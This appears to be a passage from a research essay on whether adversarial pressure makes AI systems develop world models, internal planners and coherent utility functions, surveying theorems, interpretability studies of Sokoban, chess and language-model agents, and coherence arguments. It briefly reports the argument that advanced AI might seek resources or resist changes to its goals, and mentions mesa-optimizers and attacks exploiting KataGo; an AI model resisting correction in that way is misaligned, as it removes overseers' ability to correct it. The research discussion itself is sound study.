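A system that falls short of the theorems' assumptions may still have a good world model. The theorems show that low regret guarantees one, but not that a system with high regret lacks one. Richens and colleagues tested such a case in 2025, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to only a few of the states. The agent learned from a record of random moves, and a longer record let it achieve longer goals.

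Richens and colleagues' agent failed completely at some goals of every length they tested, however long the record was, so its worst-case failure rate was 1. The theorem's limit on the model's error divides by one minus this rate, which is zero here, so it guarantees nothing. Yet a simplified version of the questioning procedure still recovered the probabilities of moving between states with a low average error. This error was about half as large when the agent could handle goals four times as long with an average regret of 0.04, which is roughly the decrease the theorem would predict for a competent agent.

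An adversary who could choose this agent's goals would make it fail every time. Yet the agent's choices contained a fairly accurate description of its world, so someone who looked only at its worst results might wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing. But the experiment used a very small environment, and a low average error can hide large errors about a few transitions, which could be the ones where the agent fails.

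Nayebi's theorem allows this combination because a rare but total failure barely raises average regret. If an agent failed completely at one prediction task in a thousand and was perfect at the rest, Nayebi's limit on the average error of its model would be almost as tight as for an agent that never failed.

KataGo is a more striking example, because its programmers gave it the rules of Go, so it can predict the board after any sequence of moves without error. It also has a search procedure and a network that scores positions, which completes the three parts of agent structure. Amateur-level attackers still beat it. Richens and Everitt prove that someone with an accurate causal model can work out a low-regret policy, but they set no limit on the computation this takes. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, but no computer can reliably find it. KataGo therefore has to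 estimate who is winning, and its attackers exploit errors in that estimate.

The Pokémon program shows that a system can become much more exploitable just by acting more predictably, with no change to its model. For each decision, the program calculates a mixture of moves that should be hard to exploit. If it picks at random according to that mixture, an opponent who knows the mixture gains an average of 0.0004 per decision, on a scale where a loss counts as −1 and a win as 1. If it always plays the most likely move instead, the opponent gains 0.117, nearly 300 times as much. *PokaiTrainer* bases these figures on the program's own estimates of what each move is worth, so they leave out any errors in those estimates.

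Low exploitability does not imply a broad world model, as the poker program Cepheus and the rock-paper-scissors player who rolls dice to choose moves both show. KataGo, by contrast, can simulate any legal continuation of a Go game but still loses to opponents whom most amateurs could beat.

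## Whether information in a policy amounts to structure inside the system

KataGo has a world model because its programmers wrote the rules of Go into it. A network that learns everything from training may not have one. The third claim in the chain is that the facts an observer can recover from such a network's choices correspond to something inside the network that functions as a world model.

### What an observer reconstructs

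The X–Y example shows that a policy can contain information without a matching structure inside the system. A questioner worked out the probability 0.9 from the agent's guess, which flipped from 1 to 0 when q, the chance of forcing Y to 0, passed 0.444. Suppose the agent were replaced with a table that lists a guess for every value of q from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. The first 445 guesses would be 1 and the other 556 would be 0. The questioner could still work out the probability 0.9, but the table does not store that probability, and looking up a guess does not involve calculating it.

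A critic who wrote a detailed summary of the causal theorem objects on these grounds to calling its result a world model. In the usual sense, a world model is a part of a mind that other parts consult. The theorem shows only that someone who asks the agent the right questions can construct an accurate causal network from the answers. The critic compares this with the "as if" in von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem.

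The recovered network also depends on which variables the questioner chooses. If someone questions a doctor about heart disease in terms of salt intake, blood pressure and stiff arteries, the procedure produces a network of those three variables. If they use diet, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy instead, it produces a different network. Both may be accurate, but a model inside the doctor's head would have its own variables, regardless of the questions. The critic therefore describes the result as the causal beliefs that an agent's behaviour implies, given a set of variables.

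Richens's reply to the summary is only about agents that get no description of what has changed, so it doesn't answer the objection about structure. In the later paper on agents with many goals, Richens and colleagues largely concede the point. They say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or any other purpose.

The information must still be in the system in some form, because the system produces the choices. Richens and colleagues point out that a network's policy depends on its activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. Anything a questioner can recover from the policy is therefore also present in the activations. The activations can also contain information that can't be recovered from the policy. An agent with a good model may plan so badly that its choices don't reveal the model, but someone who examines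 the activations might still find it.

Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, which may be wrong. One can then recover that model, including its mistakes, by asking the same questions. This result is closer to what the critic wants, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which has to be shown to establish the third claim.

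Part of the dispute is about what "world model" and "structure" mean. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and much else, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. In that broad sense the table of guesses has a world model, and the third claim is true but not very informative. The claim is more informative if "structure" means a part of the system that someone could find and alter, with predictable effects on what the system does.

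### What memory has to keep apart

Nayebi's theorem about memory, the one with the two patients, bears more directly on a system's internals. It limits how often a low-regret agent can merge two histories that call for confident but opposite bets. Suppose the better bet in such a pair wins at least 90% of the time, and the agent's average normalized regret over pairs of histories is 0.01. Then at most 2.25% of the tests can involve two merged histories that call for opposite bets.

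"Memory" here means any summary of the past on which the agent's bets depend. The theorem specifies which histories the summary must distinguish, but not how. A complete transcript distinguishes every history, so it satisfies the theorem without the agent having predicted anything. A table with a row for each history also satisfies it.

Nayebi also proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must have equivalent memories, meaning each can be translated into the other. This holds only if neither memory records distinctions the tests do not require, which excludes a transcript because it records far more. When the tests fall into separate groups, a low-regret agent must preserve the distinctions that matter to each group, a property Nayebi calls informational modularity. A single memory without separate parts could preserve them all, so the result does not imply separate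 components.

Even a compact memory that predicts well may contain less than a full model of the environment. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish two things such a memory could model. It could model how the environment would respond to any sequence of actions, or it could model the interaction that actually takes place, given how this particular agent behaves.

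Their example amounts to a hidden coin. One action tosses the coin again and another leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets a reading of the coin that is wrong, say, 10% of the time. After one reading of heads, the chance of heads is 90%. After two it is 98.8%, after three 99.9%, and each further reading of heads raises it again. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions therefore needs infinitely many states. But if the agent always tosses the coin again after two or three readings, only a few of these probabilities arise, and a model with a few states can predict everything that happens.

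Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact representation learned from an agent's own experience may describe the agent's habits and the environment together, rather than how the environment would respond to other actions. A self-play program could have the same problem, because it learns mainly from positions that its own style of play leads to.

### A theorem that does reach structure

A theorem that describes only an agent's inputs and outputs cannot show what is inside the agent. To prove something about internal structure, a researcher has to assume something about how the agent is built. Wentworth's repaired version of the good regulator theorem assumes that the controller has two stages. The first stage receives the evidence and passes a signal to the second, which gets the signal along with information about which of several games it has to play. If the controller does as well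 as possible in all the games, the signal must be equivalent to a list of how probable each state of the system is. The second stage then depends on those probabilities, but only because the theorem assumes that all the evidence has to pass through the signal.

The theorem from the Dovetail fellowship, about policies that run on simple finite machines, derives structure from robustness in a similar way. It has three ingredients:

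1. *Growing environments.* Each stage keeps all the states of the previous one and adds new ones, which no action can reach from the old ones. A problem is a starting state together with a goal, and later stages add more problems.
2. *A running total.* A policy's score at each stage is the sum of its chances of success on all the problems so far. The faster this total grows, the more robust the policy is.
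3. *Finite machines.* Every policy runs on a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine reads the history and the goal one symbol at a time, and each symbol determines its next state. The state in which it stops determines the action.

Suppose each stage adds a separate maze in which a sign at every junction points towards the exit, and every route to the exit includes both left and right turns. A policy that always turns left solves none. A lookup table that stores the correct turns for the first 100 mazes and turns left everywhere else solves 100, whether there are a thousand mazes or a million.

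The same limit applies to every lookup table. Each input contains the goal and the starting state, so a finite table can list only finitely many problems, and each of them adds at most one point to the total. On every other problem the table takes its default action. Its total can therefore exceed the total from always taking that action by at most a fixed amount, however large the environment becomes.

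A policy that follows the latest sign solves every maze, so its total keeps growing and it cannot be a lookup table. More generally, if a policy's total grows faster than that of any constant action, it must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. Otherwise it would be a lookup table, taking the same action on all but finitely many inputs. A machine with finitely many internal states can process infinitely many inputs only by returning to earlier states. This gives the two cycles counted in the proof, one for each action, but the cycles can share states. For example, a machine that switches between "left" and "right" with every symbol uses the same two-state cycle for both actions.

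A policy can have these cycles without being a planner. The policy that obeys signs needs only two internal states, one for each turn, and loops that keep it in the same state until the sign changes. It has no map, doesn't compare routes, and doesn't record which outcomes are better. The cycles show that a machine sorts infinitely many inputs by some pattern they share, which a table cannot do.

The theorem also depends on an endless series of environments. A test of a real system can include only finitely many problems, so it cannot show that the system's total keeps growing indefinitely. The proposed next steps are to extend the proof to more powerful kinds of machine and to add assumptions about the environment that simple rules could not satisfy. Altair's programme is missing the same piece.

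### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Researchers can also look for structure directly, mostly with two methods. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some fact, such as a future move, from a network's activations. Richens and colleagues note that a successful probe can leave it unclear whether the model is in the network, the probe or both. A useful check is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input or on an untrained network. An intervention tests whether the network uses the information by changing the activations and seeing whether behaviour changes to match.

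The best evidence of a learned planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. Its training was model-free, meaning it learned from rewards and nobody gave it a model of the game or trained it to build one. The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries activations over from one move to the next.

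Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the player's path. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square, yet these probes did far better than probes given the raw board. The predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the network had made the moves. In some levels the first route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it.

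The plans also improved with extra computation. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five moves, the network had 15 extra passes through its layers, and the decoded plans predicted its later moves better. Among versions of the network saved during training, the ones in which probes could decode the plans well were also the ones that solved additional levels when given extra passes.

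To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They then changed its activations in the directions that the probes associated with the long route, and as a control they added random directions of similar size. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network solved by the long route:

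| Layer changed | Player's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes also sometimes had the desired effect, but much less often. The plans that the probes decode therefore at least partly determine the moves.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a very similar network builds its plans. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number marks part of a path, such as a square from which the player will push a box to the right. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had carried over from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did this to the other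 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random.

The network builds its plan from both ends. Some weights extend a path forwards from a box, square by square, and others extend one backwards from a target. When a path runs into a wall, negative activations spread back along the path and erase it. If there are two routes for the same box, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level, which would be hard to explain if it had memorized routes.

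This mechanism has all three parts of agent structure to some degree. Its weights encode which square each push leads to, which is part of a world model. Growing and pruning paths is a form of planning, and the strength of a path's activations works roughly like a score. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore present the network as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

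The network still falls short of what Wentworth asked for, because its parts are not separable. The same weights encode where a push leads and extend the plan, so no one could replace the world model without changing the planner. The score is also incomplete, because training deducted 0.1 points for every move but the activations do not record a path's length. The network usually picks the shorter path because that path is the first to join a box to a target, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take a longer one.

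### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess has an opponent, and a network that plays it well may need to take the opponent's replies into account. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a search procedure. Jenner and colleagues used the network alone, which picks a move after a single pass through 15 layers, and tested it on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version does not.

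Each puzzle has a best line of play that begins with the network's move, the opponent's reply and the network's follow-up. Jenner and colleagues changed the board slightly, for instance by adding a piece, and ran the network on the altered position. They then copied the activations for a single square from that run into a run on the original position. In the tenth layer, copying the square where the follow-up would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Most other squares had a much smaller effect, and even the most influential of them would on average have cut the probability only to about 37%.

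One attention head carries much of this information from the follow-up's square to the square of the first move. The head has 4,096 connections between pairs of squares, and Jenner and colleagues removed only the one between these two. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. A probe also correctly predicted the follow-up's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

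These results concern a single line of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. They also chose difficult puzzles that the network solves, so the results do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* later identified more attention heads involved in look-ahead.

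Sandmann and colleagues asked whether look-ahead decides the move. For each layer, they read out the move the network would choose if its calculation stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. A probe could still decode the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles the network solves, and removing the same connection again lowered the probability of the correct move.

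The correct move in these puzzles was usually forceful, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In about two-thirds, the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, so they shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong in this way. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

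The network plays about 600 Elo points better in full games with the last layer than without it. Caution helps in most positions but fails in the rare ones where a sacrifice wins. The training objective favors the correct move in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on them, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average.

A researcher who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed it controls the network's play would therefore predict the wrong move in thousands of puzzles. Someone who saw only the wrong moves might wrongly conclude that the network had not found the winning line.

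### Maps and plans in a language model

The evidence for language models is weaker. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to navigate to a goal on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text and wrote out its reasoning before each move.

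A probe could identify what was on each square (a wall, an open space, the player or the goal) with about 70% accuracy from the activations just before the reasoning began. Its best result was 76%, on 11 by 11 grids, where a simpler linear probe reached 39%. The decoded maps were blurred. They placed the player and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average but often missed walls.

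Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with its decoded maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. This suggests that many mistakes come from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But often more than one of the four possible moves is good, so some of this agreement would arise by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better (about 87%) than the decoded map (82.5%). If the decoded map accurately showed what the model works from, the moves should fit it at least as well as they fit the real grid. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, though that also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

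Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves all at once. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activations from after the reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time using activations from before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain a fair amount of information about the next move and a little about the route.

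Interventions mostly failed to change the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from grids where the player or the goal was somewhere else. Changing one layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like showing it another grid. The probes show that the information is present, but there is little evidence so far that the model uses it in the form the probes read.

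### Training with and without opponents

The clearest planner in these studies comes from Sokoban, a game without an opponent, where nothing reacts to the player except the boxes being pushed. Its puzzles vary a great deal and mistakes can't be undone, and that was enough for model-free training to produce a planner. Opponents are therefore not necessary for this kind of structure. The network's design probably helped, since it repeats the same calculation at every square and can extend a path over several passes. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a more conventional network, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

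Leela's case is harder to interpret because its look-ahead might have appeared even if no opponent had ever punished a mistake. Its training games came from self-play, so they included an opponent, but Jenner and colleagues explain that the network they studied learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's search. Training therefore rewarded it for matching a planner's output, and calculating a few moves ahead is one way to do that.

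The Generals.io network is a better case in one respect, because it learned only from wins and losses against itself, but no one has tested whether it plans. To test directly what opponents contribute, researchers could train the same network on the same game with and without them, then compare the internal structure of the two results. None of these studies did this.

Opponents might have more influence on whether a system's planner controls its behaviour than on whether the system has a planner at all. Sandmann and colleagues think the chess positions in which caution overrides look-ahead almost never came up in training. Training against an opponent who sought out such positions would create pressure to correct the override. KataGo's record suggests the correction might cover only the positions the opponent had found.

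## Whether worst-case pressure makes choices fit one utility function

A system can contain a planner, as the Sokoban network does, and still have conflicting goals. The fourth claim in the chain is that pressure from adversaries removes these conflicts until the system's choices fit a single utility function. Some well-known theorems show that a strategy with the best worst case is also the best strategy for someone with certain beliefs. They do not establish the claim, because they take the utility function as given and derive only the beliefs.

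### The utility function behind the score

Regret compares a policy's average score with the best policy's, using the same utility function for both. A policy with no regret maximizes expected utility by definition. Low regret can't count as evidence that capable agents turn into expected-utility maximizers, because regret already uses expected utility to measure capability.

The theorem about many goals makes this assumption separately for each goal and never requires the agent to choose between goals. It would apply to a household robot that is excellent at both cleaning the kitchen and charging its battery. It would still apply if the robot, left to choose between the two, gave up a clean kitchen for a full battery one day and did the reverse the next, at a loss each time.

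### Games with only a win and a loss

If a game can only end in a win or a loss and a player knows the odds, the player's preferences will be consistent as long as they always prefer the higher chance of winning. Every option amounts to some chance of winning, so the player can compare any two options, and their preferences never form a cycle. The preferences also satisfy independence. For example, if the player prefers a 60% chance to a 50% chance, mixing each half-and-half with a 20% chance gives 40% and 35%, in the same order. These choices fit a utility function of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, which represents only a preference for winning over losing.

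A draw adds a trade-off. Tournaments usually award half a point for one, so a player should accept a draw over a 45% chance of winning but turn it down for a 65% chance. A player who does the opposite loses an average of 0.05 points in the first case and 0.15 in the second, and training on the tournament score would tend to correct both mistakes. So selection can make trade-offs consistent if the score covers them, and the value of a draw then comes from the scoring rule.

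Preferences that don't affect the score can stay inconsistent. Suppose a Go program often has several moves that all win for certain. Among these, it might prefer a larger margin to a shorter game, a shorter game to a lower electricity bill, and a lower electricity bill to a larger margin. Someone who could offer it trades among the three could run a money pump, charging it a small fee for each trade around the cycle. Its Go opponents can't exploit the cycle, because the program wins whichever of these moves it picks, so training creates no pressure to remove the cycle.

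Poker results differ only in the number of chips won or lost. The program that computed Cepheus's strategy counted every chip equally and did not need to trade chips off against anything else.

### Worst-case strategies as best responses

Opponents do test how a player handles uncertainty, and in finite two-player zero-sum games, playing for the best worst-case average is consistent with maximising expected score under a single belief about the opponent. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that every such game has a value, and that the opponent has some mix of strategies against which nobody can average more than that value. A maximin strategy, which gives the best worst-case average, earns at least the value against everyone, so no strategy does better against this mix. A player who believed that the opponent would use the mix, and who wanted the highest average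 score, could therefore choose the maximin strategy. Statisticians call such a belief, held before seeing any evidence, a prior.

In the X–Y example, an agent that isn't told the value of X can limit its regret to 0.34 by guessing at random. This strategy is also consistent with having a prior over X. An agent that believed X was 0 with probability 4/7 would expect a regret of 0.6 × 4/7 from guessing 1 and 0.8 × 3/7 from guessing 0. Both equal 0.34, so guessing at random is among its best choices.

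But a strategy can easily fit some prior without being hard to beat. Given the same belief about X, always guessing 1 is as good as guessing at random, even though its regret can reach 0.6. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" is a best response to an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, but it is very easy to exploit.

The player also doesn't have to believe the prior. Cepheus plays as if it were certain of facing a perfect opponent, but this certainty is only in an observer's description of the program.

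### Undominated strategies

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved a related result that doesn't need an opponent. It concerns procedures for making decisions from data, such as a rule for accepting or rejecting a batch of goods after testing a sample. How well a procedure does can depend on the state of the world, which in this example is the share of goods that are faulty. Under fairly weak conditions, Wald's complete class theorem shows that for any procedure, there is one that is optimal for some prior over the possible states and does at least as well as the original in every state.

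For example, suppose a player can bet on A, which pays 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise, bet on not-A, which pays the reverse, or take a guaranteed 0.4. On a graph with the payoff if A happens on one axis and the payoff if it doesn't on the other, the bets are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the safe option is at (0.4, 0.4). Tossing a coin to choose between the bets pays an average of 0.5 whether or not A happens, so it dominates the safe option. No prior makes the safe option best either, because at least one of the bets must have a 50% or better chance of winning, and so an expected payoff of at least 0.5.

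The undominated strategies lie along the upper right edge of the region that the options and their mixtures cover. At any point on this edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. Its slope gives the relative weights of the two states, which are the prior. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, credit the coin toss to Howard Raiffa, who used it in 1961 to argue against avoiding bets with unknown odds.

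The version of the theorem in *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) requires the set of states to be compact, as any finite set is, and the expected loss to vary continuously from state to state. The set of achievable losses must also include its lower boundary. Otherwise, a player might be able to get the loss as close to zero as they liked but never to zero, and so would have no best procedure. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) notes that the minimax theorem needs similar conditions. Poker and Go meet these conditions because they have finitely many positions and moves.

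In infinite settings, an undominated choice may not maximize expected utility under any prior. *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a game in which a player either refuses to play or names a whole number. The player loses by naming the hidden number and wins by naming any other. Refusing is undominated because any number might be the hidden one. But if a loss subtracts a million points and a win adds one, no prior makes refusing the best choice. Any prior must give some numbers a probability below one in two million, and naming one of those has a positive expected score.

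This counterexample works only if players can't choose at random. A player who picks at random from the first two million numbers averages about half a point even if the hidden number is among them, and more if it isn't. Selection for the best worst-case average would therefore eliminate the player who refuses.

In infinite settings, expected utility can also fail to rule out dominated choices. *Savage Without Monotonicity* examines Leonard Savage's version of the theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Savage's theory allows an event with positive probability to consist of infinitely many cases that each have probability zero. Suppose one option is better than another by 1 in the first case, by 1/2 in the next, by 1/3 in the next, and so on. For any positive amount, only finitely many of the gains exceed it, and those cases together have probability zero,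 so the expected improvement is zero. An expected-utility maximizer is therefore indifferent between the two options, although one is better in every case of an event with positive probability.

A more basic limitation applies to finite games too. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences over what happens in each state. Wald's procedures already assign a numerical loss to every result. The theorem adds a prior to those losses, so it supports the claim that a well-selected system acts on consistent beliefs about how to score well, but it doesn't explain where the losses come from.

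### Caution about unknown odds

Many people make choices that no single prior fits. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People win $100 if they correctly bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Many don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer the urn with known proportions. If they thought black had less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, they should be keen to bet on red there, and if they thought red had less than a 50% chance, they should be keen to bet on black.

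An opponent can make this caution look sensible. Suppose the opponent sets the chance of A anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and the player chooses between one bet and a safe option worth 0.4. A player who looks only at the worst case reasons as follows:

| Bet on offer | Worst-case average | Player's choice | Probability of A that fits the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A | 0.3 | Safe option | At most 0.4 |
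| On not-A | 0.3 | Safe option | At least 0.6 |

No single probability of A fits both choices, and changing the utilities doesn't help. If the safe option is a known 40% chance of winning the same prize, the only outcomes are winning and not winning, and the player clearly prefers winning. Having only two outcomes therefore guarantees consistency only if the player knows the odds.

This player violates independence. The player values each bet at 0.3, so independence requires valuing a coin toss between them at 0.3 too. But if the opponent has already set the chance of A, the toss guarantees an average of 0.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, but require independence only for mixtures with options whose payoff doesn't depend on the unknown state. They also assume that mixing two equally good options never makes the player worse off, and that an option at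 least as good in every state is at least as good overall.

They prove that preferences meet these conditions exactly when the player has one utility function and a set of priors, and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. A worst-case chooser can therefore have one utility function without maximizing expected utility. *On The Independence Axiom* argues more generally that people can rank their options consistently without independence, although their preferences then need not take the form of expected utility.

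### One fixed chance or a fresh choice each time

Gilboa and Schmeidler present worst-case choice as an alternative to expected utility, but *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) shows that Wald's own worst-case rule always produces choices that an expected-utility maximizer could make. The results differ because Wald's statistician picks a complete plan before learning anything, while the cautious player above judges each offer separately.

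Suppose the player gets each offer half the time and plans ahead. The best plan depends on whether the opponent sets the chance of A once, for both offers, or sets it again after seeing each offer. The table gives the worst-case average for each plan:

| Plan | One fixed chance | Fresh choice each time |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe option | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bet on A, but not on not-A | 0.35 | 0.35 |
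| Bet on not-A, but not on A | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Take both bets | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If the chance of A is fixed, any value that makes one bet worse makes the other better, so taking both guarantees 0.5. Taking both is consistent with a single prior, such as a 50% chance of A. But an opponent who can reset the chance for each bet can make it 0.3 when the player is offered a bet on A and 0.7 when the player is offered a bet on not-A. Each bet then wins only 30% of the time, so the player is right to be cautious.

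Even the cautious plan fits a kind of prior, because it is the best response if the player expects the opponent to make A unlikely whenever the player can bet on it. An observer will therefore find the player's choices consistent only if they recognize that the probability of A depends on the bet offered.

Caution is a mistake when the chance of A is fixed but the player reconsiders at every offer. The player may plan to take both bets, but when the bet on A is offered, its worst case is only 0.3, so the player takes the safe 0.4 instead. The player turns down the other bet for the same reason and ends up with 0.4 instead of 0.5. It would therefore be worth paying up to 0.1 a round for a way to stick to the plan.

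Greinecker and Kuzmics found the same problem in financial markets, where traders can commit themselves with limit orders (instructions to buy or sell at certain prices). Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth 1 or −1. A trader thinks the chance of 1 is between a quarter and three-quarters, so the expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the price is inside that range, a worst-case trader refuses to trade, because either buying or selling could lose money on average.

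Now suppose the trader has to place an order before seeing the price, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1 and is unrelated to the asset's value. An order to buy a unit at prices between −0.5 and 0 and sell one at prices between 0 and 0.5 adds 0.125 to the average profit. The asset's value doesn't affect this gain, because the expected purchases and sales cancel out. So the worst-case trader should place an order that an expected-utility maximizer could also have placed. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove this for many models of aversion to unknown odds, provided that the trader is risk-averse or risk-neutral, or that no single price has a positive probability.

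This result also has an exception, similar to the one for an opponent who chooses afresh. If the asset's value can depend on the price in any way, a worst-case trader may refuse to trade at any price between −1 and 1. That refusal is also consistent with a prior under which the price always equals the asset's expected value.

Training that selects policies by total score rewards whole plans rather than individual choices that look safe. If an environment's hidden settings stay fixed across many decisions, this training should favour policies that behave as if those settings had consistent probabilities. If an attacker can respond to each decision separately, the training should favour policies that look inconsistent to anyone who ignores the attacker. Adversarial pressure therefore makes beliefs about a fixed world more coherent only when the adversary can't change that world between decisions.

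### Whether fitting a utility function means having a goal

Even a perfect fit may reveal little about what a system is trying to do. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how to construct, for any policy, a utility function that the policy maximizes perfectly. The function assigns 1 to whatever action the policy would take, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to every other action. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. It is hard to see how anyone could exploit the twitching robot, because it doesn't seem to want anything.

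The recipe works because this utility function assigns values to whole histories. Expected-utility theory is more restrictive if the outcomes are states of the world at one moment, such as owning contract B, but it doesn't require a system to care only about such states. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a 2026 post, adds that an agent with preferences about its own actions could in theory be as competitive as any other.

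Shah criticizes the argument that an advanced AI system will seek resources or resist changes to its goals because it must look like an expected-utility maximizer. That argument needs the separate premise that the system has goals. Shah accepts that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would probably have goals, since the function would have to be fairly simple, and that people may have reasons to build such systems.

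Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the question is how likely different behaviours are, not which are logically possible. An observer can invent a utility function to fit any behaviour, but the system may still be in conflict with itself. Grace imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple has a reason to settle its disagreement and drive off.

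In a more practical example, an AI assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. Its owner now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes the extra money was for. If the assistant wants a good membership at a low price but weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards, although someone could say it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. Such waste gives the assistant, its developers and its users a reason to make its preferences more consistent, and competition from less wasteful assistants would add to the pressure.

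Grace expects such corrections to produce a more consistent version of the original preferences. A system that treats a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue ones would more plausibly settle on 12 than come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. It would also waste less and so pursue its aims more effectively. But Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The argument may not apply to a system without preferences, although competition might still push such a system to manage useful resources consistently.

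Adversarial training puts more pressure on an inconsistency the more it hurts the system's results. The chess player who misjudges draws loses a fraction of a point each time, so selection can act against the error, but the Go program's cycle of preferences doesn't lose it any games. Grace's argument gives a reason to expect that cycle to disappear only if someone outside the game cares about it, such as the person who pays for the electricity.

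### Avoiding money pumps with incomplete preferences

Thornley argues that an agent can avoid exploitation without becoming an expected-utility maximizer. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they valued the two equally, they would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. But they may still have no preference, in which case their preferences violate completeness.

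This seems to leave them open to a money pump. Suppose they own the egg, and someone offers to swap it for the album, then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. Neither swap goes against their preferences, so they may accept both and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley's remedy is to never choose an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up the egg, they would then keep the album rather than take the egg back at a loss.

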